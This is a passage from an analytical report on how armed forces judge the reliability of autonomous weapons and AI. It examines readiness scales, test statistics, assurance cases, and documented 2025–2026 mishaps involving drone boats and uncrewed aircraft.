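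The directive sets no pass mark. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and the weapon must be "sufficiently robust" to minimise failures. The Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking anything. That clarification is sensible, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. Two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking the rules.

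These reviews do not use readiness levels, so a weapon at level 7 could in principle pass the fielding review while one at level 9 fails it.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in July, and by early December no public report had confirmed that the Pentagon had issued it, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

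The memorandum sets no failure rate. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", without the probability that engineers normally include. It orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to produce standard methods for testing AI within 120 days and to publish them "where appropriate". Standard methods would make it easier to compare results between programmes, and a future threshold would need them, but they don't establish which result is good enough.

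Senator Ruben Gallego saw a risk that the new version would be weaker. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the order, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could shorten testing and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He argued that an enemy might even provoke such an incident to persuade a host country to close an American base. He asked about safeguards and how the department was balancing speed against the risk of manipulation by enemies, but he did not ask for a maximum failure rate.

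Congress has not set a number either. It had not legislated on the reliability of the department's AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and add criteria for testing. The criterion for failures, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), is that systems should be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", which is almost word for word what the directive already requires.

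The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could be more useful than the new criteria for setting a number, because aviation regulators derived their numbers from accident records. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

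### International texts

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains no test threshold. States that endorse it agree that military AI should have well-defined uses and undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" within those uses throughout its life, and that they should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By September 2025, 58 countries had endorsed it, according to the Department of Defense, but Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan were not among them. The declaration is not legally binding, so any threshold in it would have been only a recommendation.

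Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drawing up rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The decision sets no test threshold.

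The experts could still propose a number, but that seems unlikely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes how governments have struggled even to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. They would need to settle that definition before they could agree on how often such a weapon may fail. They would also need a way to check each other's test results, which armed forces rarely share.

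### Documented motives and conjecture

In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the environment, according to Just Security. That explanation concerns how much control people should have. It is reasonable to guess that the department avoids setting a numerical threshold for failure rates for the same reason, but nobody there seems to have said so publicly.

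Speed is another documented motive. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He was complaining about committees and staffing cycles that take months or years. He did not mention a numerical standard, though one could well add to such delays.

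In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether reviewers apply a consistent standard. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

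Other motives are plausible, but they are conjecture. A published threshold might help an enemy estimate how many drones will get through. It could embarrass the government after a fatal mistake by showing that officials had accepted such mistakes in advance. It might also force an army to reject a weapon that was flawed but better than anything else it had.

A reviewer using judgement can notice things that a fixed pass mark would miss, for example that all the successful trials took place in good weather, or that the one failure was much more worrying than one would think from the average. But judgement needs enough qualified people, and the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to NPR.

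Officials could set a number without giving up secrecy or flexibility. Reviewers could use a secret threshold, and the deputy secretary could waive it in an emergency, just as the reviews can be waived now. Aviation regulators combine numerical targets with extensive engineering judgement. Officials deciding whether a weapon's failure rate is acceptable need some figure in mind anyway. If they wrote it down before seeing the test results, they would find it harder to change it to fit a weapon they already wanted.

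## Readiness scales written for autonomy and AI

The main readiness scales for autonomy and AI do not specify an acceptable failure rate. They do call for evidence that ordinary TRLs leave out, such as whether operators understand the system and whether its training data match the mission. The Pentagon's testing guidance is more useful for measurement, because an army could use its methods to make level 8 a quantitative claim.

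### The space autonomy levels

In 2019 the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, formed a group to look for ways to cooperate on autonomy in space. The group's Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness levels, which Hobbs and colleagues published in 2022, are meant to supplement TRLs, not replace them. Each of the nine levels covers four aspects of maturity:

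- Assurance is how far engineers have shown that the autonomy performs correctly.
- Context is how settled the autonomy's role is, and how close its surroundings are to the real ones.
- Implementation is the maturity of the software.
- Operations is how well the autonomy and its operators work together.

| Aspect | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Engineers test specific uses | The autonomy passes every formal test for the expected conditions, including stress tests | Missions succeed in several programmes |
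| Context | A prototype works in the final environment or a close imitation | The algorithms run in the system that will use them | Operators watch continuously for odd behaviour |
| Implementation | Early prototypes of the software exist | Developers have finished the algorithms and interfaces | An onboard monitor may step in |
| Operations | The team has a prototype interface and has quantified the risks | Tests show that operators understand the autonomy well enough to direct it | The interface meets operators' needs in normal and abnormal conditions |

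The Pentagon's TRL definitions have no equivalent of the level 8 test of operators' understanding. Level 7 requires the risks to be quantified, but the scale sets no limit on them.

Level 9 is stricter here than on NASA's ordinary scale, where a single Mars landing was enough. Using the software in several programmes will probably also expose it to more varied conditions. But two programmes with one successful mission each would meet the definition, and two successes show only that reliability is at least 22%, at 95% confidence.

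The implementation entry for level 7 repeats the one for level 3 word for word: "Algorithms are maturing and early prototypes of their software implementation have been coded." By level 5, developers should have completed prototypes of all the algorithms, and by level 6 the code should comply with every standard for flight software. Read literally, the scale requires less mature software at level 7 than at level 6. This is probably a drafting error, but it leaves assessors without a usable software standard for level 7.

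### Docking a spacecraft

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scale with an imaginary spacecraft that uses a neural network to dock with another. The network learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software receives rewards for good results.

At level 7, a real satellite in orbit practises its approach to a simulated one on the ground, so it cannot collide with its target. At level 8, two real spacecraft carry out the approach in stages. Before each stage, the chasing spacecraft plans its actions and waits for operators to approve them. After docking, it backs away and repeats the approach from other angles and in different light. By level 9, several programmes have used the system successfully.

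The example doesn't specify the number of dockings or how many failures are permitted. The approvals at level 8 also make the results harder to interpret. If operators reject one plan in 20 because it is bad and every docking then succeeds, the record will contain no failures, even though 5% of the software's plans were bad. Testers could solve this by logging every rejected plan, but the scale doesn't require it.

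A collision in 2005 shows why caution is needed with real spacecraft. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA's DART spacecraft tried to meet another satellite without human help and collided with it after a series of faults.

### Rating trust separately

The space scale comes with a second nine-level scale for trust. At the lowest levels, the system's designer finds its performance acceptable and understandable. Testers have to agree at levels 3 and 4, and operators have to agree from level 5 up. An operator judges the system at level 5 in simulation, at level 7 in the operational environment, and at level 8 across many conditions, including some known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators accepts and understands the system.

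The two scales are separate because operators can trust a system too much or too little. They are likely to use a system where it works badly if they trust it before it is ready, and they may switch off a ready system they distrust and lose its benefits. A manager can compare the two ratings to see which problem is more likely.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for a measured failure rate. Hobbs and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to assume automation is perfect and then lose trust quickly after any error. A rating could therefore fall after one bad flight even if the system failed exactly as often as engineers had predicted. Universal acceptance is also a strange requirement, because one sceptical operator could keep an excellent system at level 8.

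The 2025 paper describes an Air Force research programme that gives some idea of how the scales might work in practice. The team trained neural networks to inspect satellites on a hypothetical mission, and built a laboratory where small drones stand in for spacecraft. It also tested how fast the software ran on spacecraft processors. That work seems to fit level 5 for autonomy. The team left studies with operators for later, so the programme is probably no higher than level 4 for trust.

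The team and researchers at Stanford also proved mathematically that one docking network would always guide the spacecraft to its target from anywhere within a set region, and would never let it hit the target too fast. No number of trials could cover every starting point in that region. But the proof was for docking in two dimensions, and it holds for a real spacecraft only as far as the mathematical model matches reality.

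### The machine learning levels

Engineers who inspect only the code of machine learning software can miss faults that come from its data. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) therefore rewrites the scale to include data requirements at every level. Its levels run from 0 to 9, and a panel reviews the work before it moves up a level.

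At level 7, engineers build the model into a larger system. They test critical scenarios and compare each new version with earlier ones on a fixed "golden dataset". They also use metamorphic tests, which check how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, if engineers mirror a picture of a road that bends left, the steering command should change from left to right. They can run this check on thousands of pictures without knowing the correct steering angle for any of them.

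Level 8 on Lavin and colleagues' scale, like the Pentagon's, requires the technology to work in its final form and under expected conditions. It also requires several kinds of trial, including shadow testing, in which the model receives live data and developers record its output without acting on it. NASA took a similar approach when it introduced AEGIS, software that lets Mars rovers choose rocks to study. Controllers let it plan more and more steps before they let it carry any out. A shadow test on a truck would show when the software would have braked and the driver didn't, but not what would have happened if the truck had braked.

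At level 9, engineers monitor the system for changes in its data or performance. Lavin and colleagues give the example of a NASA project that uses cameras to find meteors. At its stations in Australia and New Zealand, the software mistook fireflies and other insects for meteors. The project could correct such errors after deployment because they do little harm, but an army could not rely on finding a weapon's errors after deployment.

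The scale also has a clear rule for updates, which the Pentagon's definitions lack. After any change to a component of the deployed version, the system returns to level 7 or earlier and has to pass the reviews again. A system that is updated every week might rarely be at level 9.

Lavin and colleagues set no success rate for any level, but one could appear in the "TRL Card" they require for each technology. The card records the technology's data, test results, known weaknesses and intended use. Their sample card, for version 1.0 of software that examines images of brain tissue, lists an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. It also includes warnings that the images must come from the same sensors as the training images and that a human expert must take part.

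This software is only at level 4, yet a buyer would learn more from the card than from being told only that a drone is at level 8. Attaching a similar card to every TRL rating would be an easy improvement, though someone would still have to decide what accuracy is good enough.

Medical researchers have used an adapted version of these levels to rate published work. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a system is at level 7 if a hospital has tried it in a pilot, at level 8 if an institution uses it routinely, and at level 9 if several centres have adopted it or a regulator has cleared it. These top levels mostly measure how widely a system is used, so a system could outrank a better one that fewer hospitals have bought.

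### Five criteria for military AI

Browne and Bailey, an Air Force test pilot and a researcher at the National Intelligence University, wrote their framework specifically for combat systems. They argue that TRLs overlook data quality, human trust and whether anyone can see how a model reaches its answers. They propose five criteria and acknowledge that most are hard to measure.

| Criterion | What assessors ask | What Browne and Bailey concede |
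|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' goals, orders and ethical limits, even in unfamiliar situations? | How aligned is "enough" is partly a value judgement |
| Justified confidence | Do test results show that it works reliably and at an acceptable risk? | Testing may take thousands of simulated sorties or other test cases |
| Governance | Do people oversee the system, track its versions and have a way to stop it? | Quality is hard to quantify, and reviews can become box-checking |
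| Data readiness | Do the training and test data represent the mission? | Representative data on future combat are extremely hard to get |
| Human readiness | Do users know how to work with the system and when to doubt it? | Assessments can be subjective |

A system has to meet a minimum standard on every criterion, so excellent data can't make up for untrained operators, as it could if the levels were averaged. Commanders with an urgent need could still field a system that falls short on one criterion, but they would know about the shortfall.

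Browne and Bailey leave others to set the minimum standards. For a system with a 5% error rate, they ask whether that risk is tolerable for the job, because a weapon's failure has different consequences from an advisory tool's. This is sensible, but much like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it leaves officials with an "acceptable" level that nobody has defined.

For alignment, Browne and Bailey suggest that a system could pass if it broke none of a set of rules in extensive testing. If an army tested a drone in 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from its expected missions and it broke no rule, the army could say with 95% confidence that the drone would break a rule in fewer than 0.3% of such scenarios. But Browne and Bailey also want experts to search for scenarios that cause misbehaviour, and that search would not give a rate because its scenarios would not be chosen at random.

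They also suggest that engineers might prove mathematically that a weapon will fire only if its software is more than 99% confident that the target is hostile. Even with such a proof, the weapon could fire at the wrong target, because the software's confidence can be badly wrong, as it was in the Air Force's missile-recognition program.

There is little evidence on how the framework performs in use. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) applied an earlier version to hypothetical systems with high TRLs and found that they often fell short on the AI criteria. The exercise illustrates the argument but does not test it, because the systems were not real.

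### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense describes a more practical approach in its 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems. Under task-based certification, testers approve a system for each task only after it has mastered that task and proved trustworthy at it. They use measures such as accuracy, time and safety to judge whether the system can do the whole task, instead of checking off requirements one by one.

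Suppose an army wants an uncrewed vehicle to carry food and ammunition between two depots, 20 kilometres apart on a gravel road. Testers might certify it first for daytime runs, and later for night runs, crossing a shallow ford and following a crewed truck off the road. The army could start using it on daytime runs while engineers worked on the rest.

Demonstrating 95% reliability with 95% confidence would take 59 runs without a failure for each certificate, or 236 for all four. The certificates would still not show that the vehicle can complete 95% of missions that combine the tasks. If it were exactly 95% reliable at each task and the failures were independent, it would complete only 81% of missions that combine all four (0.95⁴). Testers would also have to check what happens between tasks, for example when the vehicle leaves the road to follow the truck.

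The comparison with licensing a driver is somewhat misleading. An examiner can assume that a person who handles traffic and junctions will also recognise a cow, but can't assume this of software. A certificate for software therefore has to be narrower than a driver's licence or rest on far more testing.

The department acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time and money to develop, and that judging complex decisions can be subjective. The depot run can be judged largely objectively, because anyone can check whether the vehicle arrived on time and undamaged. It is harder to score whether the vehicle behaved properly at a checkpoint with nervous guards.

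### Using drivers as the baseline

The army still has to choose a success rate for each task. The department suggests using the standards that human operators already meet.

Suppose crewed trucks made 1,000 runs between the depots last year and completed 960 of them. The drivers' true failure rate is then probably between 3% and 5%. The army might accept a 95% completion rate from the uncrewed vehicle, slightly below the drivers' 96%, because a breakdown no longer strands a driver. Officials could defend that figure to a sceptical commander more easily than an arbitrary one.

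A short record would be much less useful. If the army had records of only 50 crewed runs, with two failures, the drivers' true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The department warns that human standards may not exist or may not suit a machine, and that some need an expert to interpret them. Its tools for applying human standards were still in development in September 2025.

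A success rate also leaves out much of what drivers do, such as reporting a damaged bridge, changing a tyre or stopping to help someone who is hurt. An army that replaced its drivers because the vehicle matched them on deliveries might not notice these other jobs until they were left undone.

### A measurable claim for level 8

With the task and the success rate settled, the army can write out a level 8 claim in full.

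| Part of the claim | For the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Task | Carry up to four tonnes between the two depots and arrive within 60 minutes, with no human help, damage or contact with anyone |
| Conditions | Day or night, −5°C to 40°C, moderate rain, normal civilian traffic, satellite navigation jammed for up to ten minutes; no snow, floodwater or enemy attack |
| Success rate | At least 95% of runs |
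| Confidence | 95%, from 124 runs with no more than two failures |
| Software version | 4.2, including its trained networks |

The army could instead require 59 runs without a failure, but a vehicle that is 99% reliable would pass that test only 55% of the time, compared with 87% for the longer test.

The depot run is an unusually easy case because the army can match the runs to the mix of darkness, rain and traffic in last year's records. Even so, the claim would no longer apply if fighting reached the road.

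A commander can see from the table that nobody has shown the vehicle to be reliable in snow, which a level 8 rating alone would not reveal.

The trial's length is a serious objection. At four runs a day, it would take a month, and a month in the dry season would include little rain. If developers updated the driving software every week, testers would get only 28 runs on each version. Even if all 28 succeeded, they would demonstrate a reliability of just under 90% at 95% confidence.

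To reduce this burden, the department recommends that developers keep safety-critical code separate from the rest, so that testers can check changes to the less critical code more lightly. A new menu on the loading screen would then not invalidate the readiness claim, but retraining the camera network would. Separating the code costs more at the start and requires modular software.

The claim is also very narrow. An army with 30 supply routes would need 3,720 runs to repeat the trial on each one. It could instead define the task as driving on any of the 30 and draw the 124 runs from all of them. This would show how the vehicle performs on the routes as a group, but the average could mask very poor performance on one route.

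### Assurance cases for the rarest failures

A trial of this size can't show that the vehicle is safe around people. Even if the vehicle hurt nobody in all 124 runs, testers could say with 95% confidence only that it would hurt someone on fewer than 2.4% of runs. At four runs a day, a rate of 2.4% would mean an injury about every ten days.

Armies can address such failures with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers break the main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They can combine evidence from trials, simulations, mathematical proofs and design documents. They also record and respond to possible "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

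One branch of the argument for the supply vehicle might concern people who step onto the road. Suppose the camera software misses one such person in 1,000, and a separate laser scanner that triggers the brakes misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person about once in 100,000 encounters.

Showing this directly would take about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure. Testing the two parts separately, with dummies and at 95% confidence for each, would take about 3,300. An assurance case can therefore support a much stronger claim with far less testing, provided the two parts fail independently.

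A good reviewer would ask about dust. If thick dust caused all of the camera's misses and also blinded the scanner, the two would fail together once in 1,000 encounters, a hundred times the rate claimed in the argument. The engineers could respond by adding a radar, which works better in dust, or by forbidding runs in dusty weather. They might never have considered the problem if they hadn't had to write down the assumption.

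But the argument's reliability depends on its reviewers' judgement. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the sensors are independent, and no formula would settle it. The department lists this among the method's limitations, because subjective judgements make it hard to calculate overall confidence in a case. It also warns that complex cases take a lot of time and money to build and maintain.

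A more basic objection is that a document can have the form of an assurance case without its rigour. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that loose new definitions of terms such as "safety cases" are weakening established assurance methods and compromising defence systems. An army could partly guard against this by requiring every branch of the case to end in evidence that an independent tester can reproduce. For the supply vehicle, that means a stated miss rate for a stated software version, rather than a developer's assurance that the camera performs well.

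### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has formally adopted a scale for only one part of this problem, the readiness of the people who will use a system. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes how in August 2025 the Pentagon endorsed a standard for human readiness levels, which a working group of nearly 30 specialists had begun refining in 2019. See, who led the writing of the standard, said on a conference panel in January 2026 that the Pentagon now treats human and technical readiness as equal and that the scale will appear in contracts, Aerospace America reported.

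Like the TRL scale, it has nine levels. In Hobbs and colleagues' summary, level 7 requires tests with representative users across a range of tasks in the operational environment, and level 8 requires people and equipment to be fully tested and approved together. Level 9 requires the intended users to have succeeded across the full range of operations, with systematic tracking of errors and accidents. These requirements would help with the supply vehicle, since soldiers have to load it and work near it. But the summary includes no error rate, and the scale was not designed to measure how well a machine makes its own decisions.

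*A holistic framework for assessing the uptake potential of EU-funded security research* describes a calculator that the EU's MultiRATE project is developing to make ordinary TRLs more consistent. The calculator is for research projects and also covers software and AI. It has indicators for each level, including some for documentation and usability.

No armed force appears to have made the space levels, the machine learning levels or Browne and Bailey's criteria a condition for buying or fielding a system. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends task-based certification, human baselines and assurance cases, but does not require programmes to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the department still lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses and systems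 that adapt.

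## What is still unknown when a system is fielded at level 7

Because no armed force appears to require any of these newer scales, an officer deciding whether to field an autonomous system will usually see an ordinary technology readiness level. The table compares the minimum evidence needed for levels 7, 8 and 9, based on the Pentagon's definitions and normal testing practice. The last column gives the main hazard if that evidence is missing.

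| Evidence about | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final configuration | A prototype at or near the planned system | The finished version | The version in service | Loss of control |
| Performance against specification | Results of a demonstration, possibly with known faults | Tests across the expected conditions, and a judgement on whether the system will meet its requirements | Operational test reports | Unintended engagement |
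| Use by ordinary troops | None; the developer's staff may operate it | None | Realistic missions with ordinary users | Misplaced trust by operators |
| Jamming and deception | Cyberattacks on software; jamming only if the testers choose it | Whatever the programme lists among its expected conditions | Colleagues playing the enemy | Exploitation by an enemy |
| Maintenance | None | Complete software documentation | Upkeep during the trial, and a process for fixing software defects | Collision after a bad repair |
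| Interaction with other systems | The prototype works in its own vehicle or aircraft | The finished system works with whatever its requirements name | It works alongside the units that take part in the trial | Attack on friendly forces, or collision |

A careful programme may have exceeded these minimums by testing its level 7 prototype against jammers with ordinary soldiers at the controls, but the officer can't tell from the rating alone whether it did.

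Small gaps in this evidence can have serious effects. Suppose engineers give an uncrewed boat a lighter battery after its demonstration. The boat now sits higher in the water and turns more sharply than its software is designed to handle, so it may spin out of control at speed. If a sailor replaces a camera and mounts it two degrees off centre, a buoy 500 metres away will appear about 17 metres from its true position. A new operator may think a green light means that the path is clear, when it means only that the sensor is switched on. If the boat follows targets by radar, an enemy could lead it away with a decoy. If it carries weapons but can't receive signals from friendly vessels, it may attack one of them. A demonstration in which the makers operate a single boat on an empty range could miss all these problems.

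### Uncrewed boats in 2025

The US Navy had three mishaps with small self-driving boats in three months of 2025. In May it tried to launch 30 of them, and the boats rejected their inputs and went into idle. Crews worked through the night and were towing boats to shore until nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Idling is a sensible fallback for one boat in open water, but thirty drifting boats endanger everyone nearby. The boats relied on software called Lattice from Anduril, an American defence company. Four sailors wrote afterwards that if nobody corrected the configuration immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

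On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a Californian harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

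The third mishap happened in July, during a test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit the stalled boat's side at speed, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

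An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both the June and July accidents. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Each part may work well alone, so evidence about the separate parts leaves a gap about how they interact. Reuters' account rests on that one source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. After the accidents, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company says it stands behind the product.

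In April, before these accidents, the Navy's drone-boat office announced a successful demonstration of software for controlling BlackSea's boats and called it a major step forward. A demonstration can succeed while the links between boats, software and crews remain unreliable, which may have happened here.

The boats' readiness levels are unpublished, so these mishaps can't show how level 7 systems in particular behave. They also happened in tests, where failures do less harm than in combat and engineers can learn from them. But BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month by August, so a fault found in a test could already be in many boats.

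### The same boats in the Iran conflict

By March 2026 one of these designs, BlackSea's five-metre Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), had patrolled for more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles during operations against Iran. The Pentagon confirmed this, according to Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*. A source also told Jeans that another GARC had become inoperable in a recent failed test in the region.

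The patrols provide evidence of limited value. Even if nothing went wrong in 450 hours, the calculation that gives 86% reliability for 20 perfect missions would show only, at 95% confidence, that failures come less than once every 150 hours on average. A boat patrolling day and night would reach 150 hours in about six days. The boats averaged about five knots, while the maker quotes their range at 22 knots, and the July collision happened at speed. Operators can drive the GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The patrol hours are evidence about the autonomy only if the software was driving.

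In July 2026, a year after the collision, the US military used three of Saronic's Corsairs to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*. Another Corsair rescued the pilot of a crashed F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. These successes show that a manufacturer can have an embarrassing test failure and still produce a useful boat. They are weaker evidence of how Corsairs would behave in a crowded shipping lane, because a port doesn't move as ships do.

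Maintenance is harder to judge from such missions. Altman (2026), in *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said in December 2026 that delivering drone boats across an ocean and sustaining them in combat is a large challenge. Ukraine has used such boats very effectively, but mostly in the Black Sea, close to its own shore. A demonstration near the factory, with the maker's technicians on the quay, also doesn't show whether sailors can repair the boat thousands of kilometres away, as they may later have to.

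It is also unknown how other people will behave around the system. In August 2024 a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over and destroyed a $186,000 uncrewed research boat, about as long as a GARC, that was collecting water samples for a US government agency. The wreck tangled in one of the yacht's propellers. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that US accident investigators found that the boat was hard to detect and that its operators had not monitored it properly. The investigators also found that no standard covers how visible such boats should be or how they should avoid collisions, according to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026). A closed range has no recreational traffic, so an uncrewed boat could avoid every obstacle there and still have this accident.

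### Aircraft with new software

A prototype can also crash after months of successful flights. On 6 April 2026 the US Air Force lost a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany crewed fighters, shortly after takeoff. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). An autopilot needs both figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. The type had been flying since August 2025, but its autopilot was a new design, as Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reported. Nobody was hurt. The company corrected the software and announced on 21 May that the type was flying again.

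Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, since the fault destroyed a test aircraft rather than one a fighter pilot was relying on. On 18 June, about ten weeks after the crash, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the Air Force had cleared its first aircraft of this kind for production and given contracts to General Atomics and Anduril. The correction was still recent when the Air Force made that decision. The aircraft's readiness level is unpublished too. General Atomics said in May that the programme was still doing "technology maturation" work, which usually comes before full development.

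Ordinary users find different problems than engineers do. During a US Army exercise in Germany, a small Anduril helicopter drone called Ghost X failed because of a rotor problem, which the company says it has fixed. An Army spokesperson told Reuters that the drone had performed strongly in cold, hot and high places, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold. A battery that drains early in the cold is a nuisance on an exercise, but in a winter war it could mean losing the drone or having it fall on someone. Specialist testing is still needed too. In November 2025, two of Anduril's winged Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida, one of them after a dive of 8,000 feet, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

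All these cases became public because somebody disclosed or leaked them. Nobody outside the programmes knows how many runs were uneventful, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

### A rare fault in a large fleet

A fault too rare to appear in testing can appear regularly once an armed force has hundreds of machines. The expected number of failures is the number of machines, times the missions each flies, times the chance of failure per mission.

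The US Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). If each flew 100 times a year, a fault that makes an aircraft uncontrollable once in 10,000 flights would occur about five times a year across the fleet.

| Flights | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (a short test programme) | 0.01 | 1% |
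| 3,000 (a very long test programme) | 0.3 | 26% |
| 50,000 (one year of the full fleet) | 5 | 99% |

Testers could make no mistakes and fly 3,000 times without seeing a fault that would cause the Air Force to lose about five aircraft every year.

A pilot who flies beside one of these aircraft faces the same one-in-10,000 chance however large the fleet is, and a larger fleet gets more done. But the people who approve the fleet are responsible for the total number of failures, and a risk that looks negligible for one prototype may be unacceptable for 500 aircraft. If the fault makes an aircraft attack the wrong target, the five yearly failures could be five attacks on civilians.

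### Identical software

The arithmetic above gives an average, but systems running identical software can fail at the same time, as the 30 boats that idled in May 2025 did.

If each of 30 boats fails on 5% of operations, an average of 1.5 boats fail per operation. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more boats fail in the same operation is about one in a million, so a commander can send a few spares and expect enough boats to arrive. But the failures could all come from a single flaw in the boats' shared software, triggered by something they all meet, such as a type of jamming. The average would still be 1.5, but all 30 boats would fail in one operation out of 20 and none in the other 19, and sending spares wouldn't help because they would fail too.

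Copies of the same program can all make the same mistake, because they respond alike unless their sensors or settings vary. Human crews can too, since they share training and doctrine, but they usually differ in how tired or suspicious they are and in whether they have seen an enemy's trick before.

An enemy that captures one boat and learns what makes it turn away can use the same method against every boat with that software. If the enemy saves the method for an important battle, earlier missions may show no sign of the weakness, and the fleet would have an excellent record until then.

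Identical software lets engineers correct a flaw in every boat at once, which is a large advantage, but it also means a bad update would reach the whole fleet. A level 7 demonstration with one or two prototypes provides almost no evidence about either effect, because it takes several machines to see whether they fail together.

### Patriot in 2003

A system well past level 7 can still have these problems. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air defence system, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, had been in service since the 1980s. No published assessment appears to give its readiness level at the time, but its years of use, including combat in 1991, fit the definition of level 9.

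Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success. But Patriot also misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles and fired on them, killing three aircrew. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

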